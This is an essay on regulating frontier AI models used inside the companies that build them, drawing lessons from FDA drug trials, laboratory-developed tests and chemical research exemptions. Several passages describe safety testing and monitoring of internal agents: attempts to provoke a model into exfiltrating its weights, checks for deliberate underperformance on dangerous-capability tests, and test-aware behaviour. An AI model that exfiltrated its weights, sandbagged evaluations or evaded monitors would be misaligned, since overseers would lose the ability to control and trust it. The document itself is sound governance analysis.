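# Where research ends and deployment begins for models used inside AI companies

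## What internal deployment means and how AI companies use their own models

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that developed it. Staff at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use their newest models before anyone outside can, usually for weeks and sometimes for months. They use them to write software, run experiments, prepare accounts and, increasingly, build the next model.

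Internal deployment is awkward for regulators because most AI law imposes duties when a model is released and exempts research, and a model in internal use fits neither category well. No one outside the company has received it, so it resembles a model still under development. But the whole company may depend on it for daily work, as most people would expect of a finished product.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, because computation is easier to measure than capability.

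An AI model is the trained network, and an AI system is the model plus the instructions, tools, permissions and interfaces through which it acts. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, focuses on systems because prompts and attached databases strongly affect what the same network can do. Anthropic, for example, describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a single language model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it.

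An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and limited human direction. The best-known examples are coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An agent's permissions are what it may read, change or run, such as a company's code, its training jobs or the internet. Two agents built on the same model can pose very different risks if one can only read code and the other can also start a training run.

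Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that develops it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use nearly the same words but add that the system must already be performing tasks and generating value. They count a tool still under construction as part of development. The two definitions can give different answers for a model that only a testing team can reach. It is available inside the company, so the wording of Stix and colleagues seems to cover it, but whether it is doing any useful work yet is open to argument. This difference matters if a duty begins on the day of internal deployment, because someone then has to determine the date.

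External deployment, or release, means making a model or system available to anyone outside the company that developed it. Giving access to a few private customers is enough, so Mythos 5 counts as released even though most people cannot use it.

### A model's life before release

A company first decides on the model's size, training data and computing budget. It then pretrains the model, a long and expensive process in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. In post-training, the company trains it to follow instructions, work through problems, use tools and refuse certain requests. During evaluation, staff and sometimes outside testers measure what the model can do, how it behaves, and whether it could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a biological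 weapon. If the company is satisfied with the results, it gives employees access to the model and may later release it to customers.

In practice the stages overlap. Companies test early versions while training continues, and what employees notice in a model can lead to another round of post-training. Kwon and Casper add that an internal system has no customers who need a stable version. The company can keep adjusting it, copying it and connecting it to other systems without reaching a natural checkpoint.

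The step from evaluation to internal use can also be very short. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026. According to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an anonymous wiki's summary of the model's safety documentation, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. The team tried to provoke the model into smuggling out its own weights, checked whether it was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous abilities, and replayed a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents.

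Stix and colleagues expect AI companies to keep a growing number of systems for internal use only, possibly for as long as the systems are in use. They reason that researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company, and that a company that automates it gains a lead over its rivals that it may prefer not to sell.

### Four activities that go by the name of research

"Research" at an AI company can refer to at least four activities, and the case for leaving each of them alone is different.

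People can experiment on a model, meaning they alter it or its training in order to learn something. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes such work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured success as the share of the gap closed between how well the weak supervisor performs alone and how well the strong model performs after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week.

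People can also evaluate a model, which means measuring what it does without changing it. With every release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

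The model can be a research tool. Anthropic also gave the weak-supervisor problem to a team of Claude agents, nine of them working in parallel according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. After 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing, they had closed 97% of the gap, though the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment. They were doing the two researchers' job, and the models they trained were the objects of study.

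Finally, the company can use the model for its ordinary work. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said in a podcast interview reported by TechSpot that the finance department uses Claude to produce financial statements.

The border between using a model as a research tool and using it for ordinary work will always be blurry, because a good deal of engineering at an AI company is both. For example, a routine upgrade at Anthropic once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, a job that would normally take two or three days. Any software company would call this maintenance, but it also supported research because the crashing jobs were training runs. The distinction between studying a model and relying on it is clearer. People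 who experiment on a model or evaluate it want to find out what it does, while people who hand it their research or their accounts have already decided, at least provisionally, to trust it with the task.

### How much the companies rely on their own models

Nearly all the evidence here comes from the companies, which choose what to count, and they don't count the same things.

The most common measure of internal use is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Rao's figure was higher, at "90%-plus". EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports that AI-generated code, which engineers must approve, rose from 50% of Google's new code in autumn 2025 to 75% by April 2026. These shares are a poor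 guide to how much faster the work goes. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

A better measure here is the share of AI research and development that models carry out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, reports an attempt to measure this. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July, sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, and graded each by how far AI had taken it over, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news account, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least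 collaborated on more than 90%. It ran none of the measured work with full autonomy. These results call for some caution because Claude did the grading. One instance investigated how people and models carry out each task, and a separate one assigned the level. Moderate grading errors would not erase such a large increase since February, but the exact 26% deserves less confidence.

The same exercise found that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time in August, as Сизов reported in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (2026). They made over a billion decisions that month, according to 凤凰网, and an automatic monitor blocked about 0.002% of their actions, which comes to some 20,000. A second monitor, which reviews work after the fact, flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of them reach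 a human reviewer.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers now run coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

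Agents have spread well beyond the research teams. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex accounts for 99.8% of OpenAI employees' combined Codex and ChatGPT output, measured in tokens (fragments of text). Agents produce far more tokens than chatbots, so the figure overstates how much they have replaced chat. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the average lawyer or recruiter at the company now generates more than 85% of their output tokens on Codex. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median user's output grew fastest in research, at 56-fold, but it also grew 32-fold in customer support, which is not research by any definition, and 13-fold in the legal department.

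### How internal versions differ from public ones

Employees often use a different system from the one customers will get. Customers reach a model through a metered interface, and the company has trained that model to refuse harmful requests and added filters. Kwon and Casper write that, internally, companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. One good reason is that a team testing how much a model could help an attacker learns little from a refusal. But a helpful-only version is also more dangerous if the wrong person gets access to it, and its only protection is the company's control over who can use it.

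An internal system may also have permissions on the developer's servers that a public chatbot lacks. It may be able to read the company's private code, write to experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Employees may be able to rewrite its standing instructions or change the tools it connects to, so one of them could cause it to do harm, deliberately or through a badly written prompt.

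Safety tests on the public product therefore provide little evidence about the internal system, even when the two share a model. Kwon and Casper add that an inspector may struggle to tell where the internal system ends. If an agent can modify the code it depends on and start training runs that change later models, the inspector has no fixed system to certify.

It is hard to know how common the riskiest arrangements are. Stix and colleagues conceded in 2025 that no public evidence showed whether companies were using internal systems with minimal scrutiny. Anthropic's monitoring figures have since provided some evidence for one company.

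### The time before release

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its public announcement. That period was much shorter, but far more may have happened in it. Anthropic says that around the time of GPT-4, its employees wrote code and documents on laptops much as people did at any other technology company. In March 2026, before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that the model let them produce about four times as much as they could have without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

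For other models, outsiders have to guess when internal use began. A chart in OpenAI's September report shows that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from around $150 in early July to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, supposed that the rise began when employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, one of the world's most capable AI systems. This inference is reasonable.

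In July 2026 OpenAI described problems it had observed with an unreleased model in internal deployment. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that an OpenAI employee welcomed the company's decision to take a "well loved" system down for further testing, even though this reduced "internal acceleration". The model had no customers, but it was already part of how OpenAI worked, so withdrawing it slowed the company in a way that withdrawing a model used only for research normally would not. If legal duties start at release, what governs such a model before then?

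## Drug law: control begins at the first human exposure

Drug companies, like AI companies, work with new and possibly dangerous products for a long time before selling them. Under US law, before giving an unapproved drug to even one person, a company must send its evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, and give the agency time to object. *Investigational New Drug Application*, part 312 of the federal drug regulations, published online in the government's eCFR, sets out the procedure.

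### Laboratory and animal work

Companies can test a new compound in a dish or in laboratory animals without asking the FDA. Part 312 exempts a drug intended solely for such tests if the shipper follows a few rules. The package must carry a warning that ends "Not for use in humans", according to a 2001 edition of FDA's *Drugs for investigational use in laboratory research animals or in vitro tests*.

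Some of this work must still meet quality standards. Part 58 of the regulations, also in the eCFR, prescribes "good laboratory practices" for studies that support or are intended to support an application to the FDA. These practices are meant to make the safety data trustworthy, and NIH's copy of part 58 includes a procedure for disqualifying testing facilities. A chemist who screens a thousand compounds to see what they do can largely ignore these standards. But a company that wants to use a toxicity study to justify a human trial must state that the study complied with part 58 or explain why it did not. The FDA therefore stays out of most early research but has considerable control over the evidence a company needs to move beyond it.

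### The application and the 30-day wait

Before the first human trial, the company must submit an investigational new drug application (IND). The IND describes what the drug contains, how the company makes it, the results of animal and laboratory tests, and the plan for the human trial. It must also name the people who concluded that the trial was reasonably safe and state where an inspector can find the records. An institutional review board, a committee that protects the subjects' rights and welfare, must separately approve each study.

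The duty applies to any "clinical investigation", which part 312 defines as an experiment in which one or more human subjects receive a drug or are otherwise involved in its use. An "experiment" here means any use of a drug other than the use of a marketed drug in medical practice. These definitions leave very little room for exceptions, since even a trial with one subject counts. A company that uses its own employees to run a trial is still the trial's "sponsor" and has all of a sponsor's duties. A purely scientific purpose doesn't exempt a trial either, because part 312 includes among early trials those in which researchers use an unapproved drug as a tool for exploring biology or disease. Under a similar rule, an AI company could not exempt its model on the grounds that it was only helping with research.

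Once the FDA receives the application, the company must wait 30 days. If the agency does not object in that time, the trial can begin, and the agency can also let it start sooner. An objection takes the form of a clinical hold, an order to delay a trial or suspend one already under way. For a first trial, the FDA can impose a hold if:

- the subjects would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
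- the investigators are not qualified;
- the brochure that informs the investigators about the drug is misleading or materially incomplete;
- the application contains too little information to assess the risks.

Another, narrower ground concerns trials for life-threatening diseases that exclude men or women who could have children. If the FDA puts a running trial on hold, the company cannot recruit new subjects, and patients already taking the drug should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. Any comments the FDA sends without a hold are only advice.

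The procedure gives the company an important advantage because a trial can start without a signed approval unless the FDA quickly finds a problem. For later trials, the FDA can also object to a study's design, but only if the design is "clearly deficient". In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the agency explains that it chose this wording to place a substantial burden on itself, because holds are costly and disruptive. It still considered a hold worthwhile when a badly designed trial would expose people to risk without producing any knowledge.

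### From the first trial to approval

Human testing usually has three phases, and the number of people exposed grows as evidence accumulates. Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people and examines how the body handles the drug and which side effects appear at higher doses. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works against a particular disease, usually in no more than several hundred patients. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand people and gathers the evidence to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks. The FDA reviews safety throughout but examines the scientific quality of the trials only from phase 2 onwards.

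The company must keep the FDA informed throughout. If it wants to raise the dose, lengthen the treatment or significantly increase the number of subjects, it must submit the change before making it, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard. If it suspects the drug caused an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction, it must report the event within 7 days of learning about it. For other serious and unexpected reactions, it has 15 days after determining that the event qualifies for reporting. The 15-day rule also covers new animal or laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people, so the company may have to report results from work it needed no permission to do.

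Part 312 also stops companies from using research as a cover for business. A company cannot promote an investigational drug as safe or effective, distribute it commercially or test-market it. It needs written permission from the FDA to charge trial subjects, and it can recover only the direct costs of supplying the drug. It also cannot "unduly prolong" a trial once the results appear good enough to support an application for approval. The company must win that approval before it can sell the drug. Doctors can then prescribe the drug without an IND, even for diseases that the label does not mention.

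Drug law's controls therefore begin when people are exposed to an unproven substance. The amount of the substance does not matter, although quantity and containment are central to chemical law. Calling the work "research" does not matter either, since everything up to approval is research. Part 312 treats "IND" as a synonym for an older name, "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug". The older name is more revealing because drug law does have a research exemption, but once people are involved a company has to claim it and accept a long list of duties in return.

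### Tests that a laboratory makes for itself

A drug in a trial leaves the company's hands, so a closer match for an AI model in internal use is the laboratory-developed test, a diagnostic test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. For example, a hospital laboratory might devise its own genetic test for a rare cancer because nobody sells one. The test stays in the building, but the laboratory sends out the results, and doctors use them to treat patients.

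The FDA has long maintained that these tests are medical devices, which would give it power over them. For decades, however, it generally chose not to apply the device rules, a policy known as "enforcement discretion". Haynes Boone's *FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests*, a law firm's summary, stresses that this tolerance is narrow. A company that makes a test in one place and uses it in another does not qualify and needs the FDA's clearance or approval before marketing it.

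The agency tried several times to end the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* recounts that in 2006 and 2007 the FDA drafted guidance for tests whose results a doctor could not independently derive, a description that would also fit many AI systems. It never finalised that guidance. In 2010 it announced that it would regulate all laboratory-developed tests, and in 2014 it produced another draft. Congress then considered the VALID Act, which would have created a separate category for diagnostic tests under the FDA, but did not pass it.

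In May 2024 the FDA finally acted alone and issued *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests*, a rule that made explicit that diagnostic products are devices even "when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The agency planned to phase out its enforcement discretion starting in May 2025. Laboratories would eventually have faced review before marketing, quality rules and a duty to report harm.

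They never did. On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas vacated the rule in a case brought by the American Clinical Laboratory Association. The FDA did not appeal. In September it published *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), which deleted the added words and called the deletion "ministerial" because the court had already cancelled them.

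In that notice, the FDA's central estimate is that dropping the rule would save about $1.4 billion a year over 20 years and forgo more than twice as much in benefits, about $3.7 billion a year, at a 7% discount rate. The agency cautioned that the ranges around these figures overlap, so the rule might have cost more than it was worth, and that the estimates leave out any effect on innovation.

### Product or service

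The dispute was over whether a test that only its maker uses is a product or a service. The Congressional Research Service identifies the two laws involved as one that regulates products, including medical devices, and another, usually called CLIA, that regulates clinical laboratories. CLIA is administered by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programmes.

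The case for calling the test a product is that it does the same job whoever makes it. Two laboratories could look for the same mutation with the same chemicals and machine, one using a purchased kit and the other its own method. A false result from either would hurt the patient equally. It seems odd that the first test needs the FDA's review and the second does not, especially since the second may have had fewer outside checks. Software makes the distinction even harder to defend. The law firm Arnold & Porter's review *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) notes that many modern tests depend on complex algorithms that resemble a device even when the laboratory offers the test as a service.

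Laboratories reply that a test is something trained people do, like a surgical operation, and not a device like the scalpel used in it. In comments to CMS, the Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), which represents about 3,100 professionals in the field, calls these tests "procedures" and an essential part of medical practice. It argues that laboratory law, accreditation and professional licensing already keep the tests safe, and that laboratories need freedom to adapt them as medicine advances. It also cites surveys in which laboratory-developed molecular tests performed very well, which count as evidence even though the association's members have an obvious interest in the outcome.

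Judge Jordan agreed with the laboratories. He read "device" to mean a physical article and concluded that a laboratory's testing is a professional service, which Congress had dealt with in a different law. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, calls the implications sweeping for laboratories, patients and doctors. But the judge was interpreting a statute, so his decision is not evidence that a test is safer when its maker keeps it in-house.

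Arnold & Porter write that the FDA still asserts authority over the components of these tests, kits that companies distribute and some software. Companies also cannot promote products labeled "research use only" for diagnosing patients, and the FDA has acted when their marketing suggested that use.

The argument has since moved to who should oversee the laboratories. In May 2026 Representative Neal Dunn introduced a bill to confirm that the tests belong under CMS rather than the FDA. It was the first bill in Congress on the subject since the ruling, according to Covington's *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act (Enhancing CLIA Act) of 2026* (2026). ASCP, a society of pathologists and laboratory staff, reports in *New Legislation Clarifies CMS Authority Over Laboratory Developed Tests* (2026) that the bill would also require CMS to create a public database of how the tests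 perform and how laboratories validated them.

CMS has meanwhile been reconsidering its laboratory rules and took public comments until September 14, 2026. In *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, the pathologist Sundling (2026) expected a proposal to loosen the rules. She wants stronger ones and points out that Congress wrote the present law after negligent laboratories harmed patients in the 1970s and 1980s. She also cites Theranos, the blood-testing company whose scandal broke in 2015. Theranos tested patients' blood in its own laboratories, so in-house use did little to protect those patients.

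A law written about products may not cover an AI model that its maker never hands over, even if the regulator is convinced that the risks are the same. Legislators who want to cover internal use should say so explicitly. They could also regulate the organisation instead of the product, as CLIA does with laboratories, and avoid deciding whether an internal model is a product.

### What would count as first exposure for an AI model?

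Taken literally, the drug definition would cover the first employee who types a question into a new model. This seems too early, because a researcher who chats with a model on an isolated machine runs little risk, and a company that tests versions throughout training would have to file paperwork constantly.

A better candidate is the moment when a model can first act on live systems, which people rely on for something besides the test. An isolated test environment, with dummy files and no internet connection, is roughly like the chemist's dish. If the model deletes everything in it, staff can restore the files and record what happened. If an agent with access to the company's working code does the same, it harms people who were not part of any experiment. On this view, a model's permissions matter more than the number of employees who use it. Anthropic's 24-hour delay before it let Mythos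 Preview into its internal agent tools came at about the right point, although it was far shorter than the FDA's 30 days and Anthropic was reviewing its own model.

Indirect exposure is harder to deal with, but drug law has a small precedent in its rule on leftover laboratory drugs. According to FindLaw's *Drugs for investigational use in laboratory research animals or in vitro tests*, a company can dispose of them in alternative ways only if this does not expose people to risk "either directly or indirectly", for instance through animals raised for food. By the same reasoning, a model with no internet connection could still expose outsiders to risk if it writes code for a product they use or helps train a model they will use later.

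Nearly all serious internal use would then count as exposure, since Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges. That may well be the correct description, but a rule based on it would treat an agent that fixes a typo in a public product the same as one that redesigns the next model's training. A regulator would need something like the phases of a drug trial, which would require more evidence as an agent's permissions grow.

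### Where the comparison fails

Subjects in a drug trial have normally given informed consent, and most of the risk falls on them. Employees might agree to work alongside an untested agent, but the potential victims of a cyberattack by the agent have agreed to nothing and may never have heard of the model. An ethics committee would have no list of subjects to protect. This makes exposure harder to identify, but it hardly weakens the case for oversight, because people who cannot refuse a risk have more need of someone else to check it.

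A drug is also fairly stable. The company can specify its chemical structure and dose, so the FDA knows what it is reviewing. An internal AI system may change within a week. Part 312 does allow some change. The FDA does not expect final specifications until the end of the investigation, and a company can wait until its annual report to disclose phase 1 changes that do not affect critical safety assessments. Similar rules might work for AI, treating broader permissions like a higher dose, longer unsupervised runs like a longer treatment, and more simultaneous copies like more subjects. But a modest round of extra training could change a model's behaviour more than any of these, perhaps without anyone noticing at first.

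Trials also need something definite to measure. A phase 2 trial tests a drug against a particular disease, often with a control group, and researchers can count how many patients recover. A general-purpose model has no single intended use and no agreed result that would show it to be safe. Unlike a drug, it may also recognise a test and behave differently, which is why Anthropic checked whether Mythos Preview was deliberately underperforming. An AI company could therefore complete three phases of trials and still learn rather little about how its model would behave with real permissions.

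The ban on commercial use also fits internal AI use badly. A drug company gains mainly data from a trial, whereas an AI company gains finished work from the first day of internal use. Applied strictly, the ban would forbid most of what AI companies now do with their unreleased models. The rule against prolonging a trial is probably more useful. A company that has learned what it needed to know about a model, but keeps using it for a year because it writes code well, is no longer doing research on that model in any ordinary sense.

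Stix and colleagues included drugs and medical devices in their survey of safety-critical industries, but they gave more attention to biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which they judged closer to AI in how fast and widely harm can spread and how hard it is to reverse. A bad drug in a phase 1 trial can injure a few dozen people, while a chemical that escapes from a factory can reach the general public.

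## Chemical law: research defined by quantity, containment and purpose

In both the United States and the European Union, making a chemical can require a company to file safety information about it, even if the chemical never leaves the factory. Both systems exempt research, and whether work qualifies depends on how much of the chemical is made, how well it is contained and what it is used for.

### The American notice and its exemption

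The main American chemical law is the Toxic Substances Control Act, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces. The act, as codified in the U.S. Code, requires a company to notify EPA at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical, meaning one not on the agency's inventory of chemicals made or processed in the country. Drugs, food and pesticides come under other laws.

EPA must then judge the risk without considering costs. If it finds that the chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can start production. If it finds an unreasonable risk, or has too little information to judge, it must limit or prohibit the chemical as far as necessary. Since Congress amended the Act in 2016, EPA has had to refund the company's fee if it misses the deadline, but the company must still wait for a decision, unlike a drug company, which can go ahead if the FDA does not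 respond in time.

None of this applies to a chemical that a company makes only in small quantities and solely for research, including research to develop a product. The company does not have to apply for the exemption, but according to EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*, it bears the entire burden of proving that it qualifies.

Under eCFR's *Definitions*, a "small" quantity is one no greater than is reasonably necessary for the research, and EPA (2024) still set no figure when it republished the definitions. EPA's *Exemptions for Research and Development and Test Marketing* (1986), a bulletin to which the agency still refers companies, gives some examples. A small quantity might be one pound of a dye additive in a laboratory, 500 pounds of a resin for performance tests, or 80,000 barrels (more than 10,000 tonnes) of crude shale oil from a pilot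 plant.

The remaining conditions concern safety. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for research and development* (2024), a technically qualified person must use the chemical or directly supervise its use. They must understand the risks and be responsible for safe methods and safety clearances. The company must review what it knows about health risks and warn the employees who work with the chemical and any researchers it supplies directly. According to the 1986 bulletin, the company must keep records for five years, and if it makes more than 100 kilograms of the chemical a year, it must record how much it made and what happened to it.

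A laboratory can skip the review of health risks if it controls exposure with practices suited to chemicals of unknown toxicity. This is sensible because a chemist who handles every new powder as if it were poisonous does not need to know which ones are. But the regulation defines a laboratory narrowly, as a contained research facility that does no production work and uses containers one person can easily handle.

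EPA judges whether work is research mainly by whether anyone is trying to learn something. Professional researchers must be monitoring tests and collecting information, and under the agency's current guidance, legitimate research generally involves specific tests within a planned programme. The work can take place in a pilot plant or even during a full-scale commercial run. A chemical also qualifies if researchers use it as a reagent to study other chemicals.

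### A chemical that the company never sells

A company would find it difficult to avoid the Act by keeping a chemical for its own use. The Act covers only manufacture "for commercial purposes", but the definition in the new-chemicals rules covers making any amount of a chemical for the manufacturer's "immediate or eventual commercial advantage". The definition does not require a sale, although it does not explicitly mention use by the manufacturer.

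The definition in a companion rule under the same Act, also in the eCFR, explicitly includes making a chemical "for use by the manufacturer, including use for product research and development". The research exemption also suggests that internal use counts. A company loses the exemption if any amount of the chemical is "processed, distributed in commerce, or used" for a commercial purpose other than research, and the word "used" would add little if only sales counted.

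A company's research therefore also counts as commercial manufacture, so it needs an exemption. The rules don't cover universities and other non-profit research organisations unless their work has an eventual commercial purpose. Chemical law also avoids the argument the FDA lost over laboratory-developed tests. Nobody has to decide whether an in-house chemical is a product or a service, because the duty applies to making the chemical.

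### Europe's two kinds of research

The EU regulates chemicals mainly through REACH, a regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Ranger (2026) explains in *EU REACH regulation* that manufacturers and importers must gather information on their chemicals' properties and register it in a central database. Registration is required only from 1 tonne a year. In April 2026, the European Commission abandoned plans for a full revision of REACH, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

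The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development (SR&D)* (2017) explains the two categories of research in REACH. One of them, "scientific research and development", is scientific experimentation, analysis or chemical research carried out under controlled conditions with less than 1 tonne of a substance a year. Controlled conditions limit the exposure of people and the environment, for example by allowing only qualified staff to handle the substance and by collecting the waste. The guidance's examples include making a chemical in a laboratory and testing its applications, but also routine quality control, which few people would call research.

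"Product and process orientated research and development", or PPORD, is scientific development in which a company uses a pilot plant or production trials to work out how to make a substance or to test its uses. ECHA's examples include testing a new catalyst, trying a new intermediate in making a drug ingredient, and checking whether a substance works in a new mixture. PPORD has no fixed limit on quantity, but the company must make only what the research requires.

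In return for this freedom, the company must give ECHA its identity, the substance's identity and any hazard classification, the estimated quantity for the year and a list of the customers taking part. It can generally start two weeks later unless ECHA objects. ECHA uses those two weeks to check that the notification is complete, so the procedure is much lighter than EPA's review.

The exemption lasts five years, and ECHA can impose conditions to ensure that only the listed customers' staff handle the substance, that they do so safely, that none of it reaches the public and that the company collects what is left over. ECHA can extend the exemption by up to five years, or by up to ten for medicines and for substances that the company does not place on the market. A company that keeps a substance in-house can therefore be exempt for longer, but it must still notify ECHA.

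### From 50 grams to 5 tonnes

Suppose a company invents a catalyst for making a plastic, to use only in its own factory. A chemist first makes 50 grams. In the United States, the company can rely on the research exemption without telling EPA, and if the laboratory follows careful practices, it only needs to document them. In the EU, the amount is too small to require registration. Because the work is scientific research under controlled conditions, it is also exempt from REACH's authorisation requirements and restrictions, which apply to some of the most dangerous substances.

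The company then sends a few grams to a university. Under the American rules, it must state in writing that the catalyst is only for research, pass on any health warning its review requires and record who received how much. In the EU, supplying even a small sample counts as placing the substance on the market, so the company must classify it and, if it is hazardous, label and package it as such. Supplying an outsider adds requirements in both systems but does not end the research exemption in either.

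Next, the company makes 200 kilograms in a year for performance tests, which exceeds the American record-keeping threshold of 100 kilograms. The work has probably also moved beyond the kind of laboratory where one person can handle every container. If so, the company must review the health risks and warn its workers. Nothing changes in the EU until production reaches 1 tonne. The company must then either register the catalyst or notify ECHA that it is conducting PPORD, and authorisation requirements and restrictions apply by default. American law has no equivalent threshold at 1 tonne, and its research exemption continues if the research needs that much.

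The pilot plant eventually uses 5 tonnes a year. While engineers are measuring how efficient the catalyst is or how long it lasts, the work can still count as research under both systems. But suppose the tests end and the managers keep using 2 of the 5 tonnes because the catalyst makes the plastic cheaper. This is now ordinary production, even though the company has sold no catalyst and none has left the site.

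In the United States, a non-research use of any amount ends the exemption for the substance, so the company should have notified EPA and waited for its decision before starting ordinary production. In the EU, the company must register the 2 tonnes and can leave the other 3 under its PPORD notification. In a similar example from ECHA, a company makes 11 tonnes, uses 2 for PPORD and registers the other 9.

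EPA and ECHA also differ over the plastic made during the trials. EPA lets the company sell it if the catalyst remains only as an impurity. Under ECHA's stricter guidance, a substance under a PPORD notification must not reach the public, even in a finished article.

### Applying purpose and containment to AI

An AI model used internally is much like this catalyst. The company doesn't sell it but uses it to produce other things faster, including software and new models.

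Chemical law's purpose test would be more lenient than drug law's. Experimenting on a model or evaluating it would clearly be research, and using it as a research tool probably would be too, since reagents qualify. Only ordinary work would fall outside the exemption, but under the American rule even a little of it would end the exemption for the whole model. A company would lose the exemption, for example, if its lawyers used an unreleased model to draft contracts. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, similarly argues that the Act's research exemption covers only systems developed and deployed solely for scientific research.

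Chemical law's lenient treatment of research tools is hard to justify for AI. A reagent helps a chemist answer a question and is usually used up in the experiment, whereas a model that does AI research can help build a more capable successor, possibly with flaws that nobody has noticed. Copying the chemical exemption would free one of the most consequential internal uses of AI from oversight because it is research.

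EPA expects specific tests within a planned programme, which would be a more useful standard for AI. AI companies record much of what their agents do, so they could describe almost any internal use as a way to collect data. A regulator could ask what question the company is trying to answer, how it will answer it and when it expects to finish. ECHA recommends that companies provide much the same information when they ask to extend a PPORD exemption. But the exemption's five-year term would be far too long for an AI model, because the company would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

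Containment transfers better to AI models. A company could treat every new model as potentially dangerous and keep it in an isolated test environment, as a careful laboratory does with an unfamiliar chemical. In return, it could put off assessing the model's risks until it gave the model access to live systems. It would then also have to warn the people who might be affected, which would be harder than in a chemical plant because they could include people outside the company.

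### What could stand for a tonne?

Laws already identify frontier models by their training compute, but this measure cannot be used to tell when research ends, because it is the same whether one researcher is testing the model on an isolated machine or thousands of copies are rewriting the company's code. Training compute is more like a chemical's hazard classification than its tonnage.

The number of running copies is closer to a quantity. Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors used nine agents, a tiny fraction of those at work across the company in August 2026. But one agent may run for a minute and another for a week, so the total computation used to run a model would be a steadier measure. A regulator could set a yearly limit on it, as REACH does for chemicals. It would make sense to apply the limit to the whole company. ECHA applies the one-tonne limit to each legal entity, so a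 company cannot gain another allowance by opening another laboratory.

Such a limit might work fairly well. Anthropic's experiment cost about as much in computing as the median OpenAI researcher was spending on AI a month by late August. A company could run dozens of similar experiments and still use much less computing than a large staff that relies on the model every day. But a thorough safety evaluation can also need a lot of computing, and a strict limit would discourage it.

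Counting users is simpler and has a precedent in the American rules on test marketing, which companies use to gauge demand for a new chemical. *Exemptions for test marketing*, J. J. Keller's copy of the regulation, requires the applicant to state the maximum quantity of the chemical it will make, how many people may receive it and how many may be exposed to it. An AI company could easily report how many employees have access to a model. But one employee can direct hundreds of agents, so the number is a better measure of the opportunities for human misuse than of how much the model is doing.

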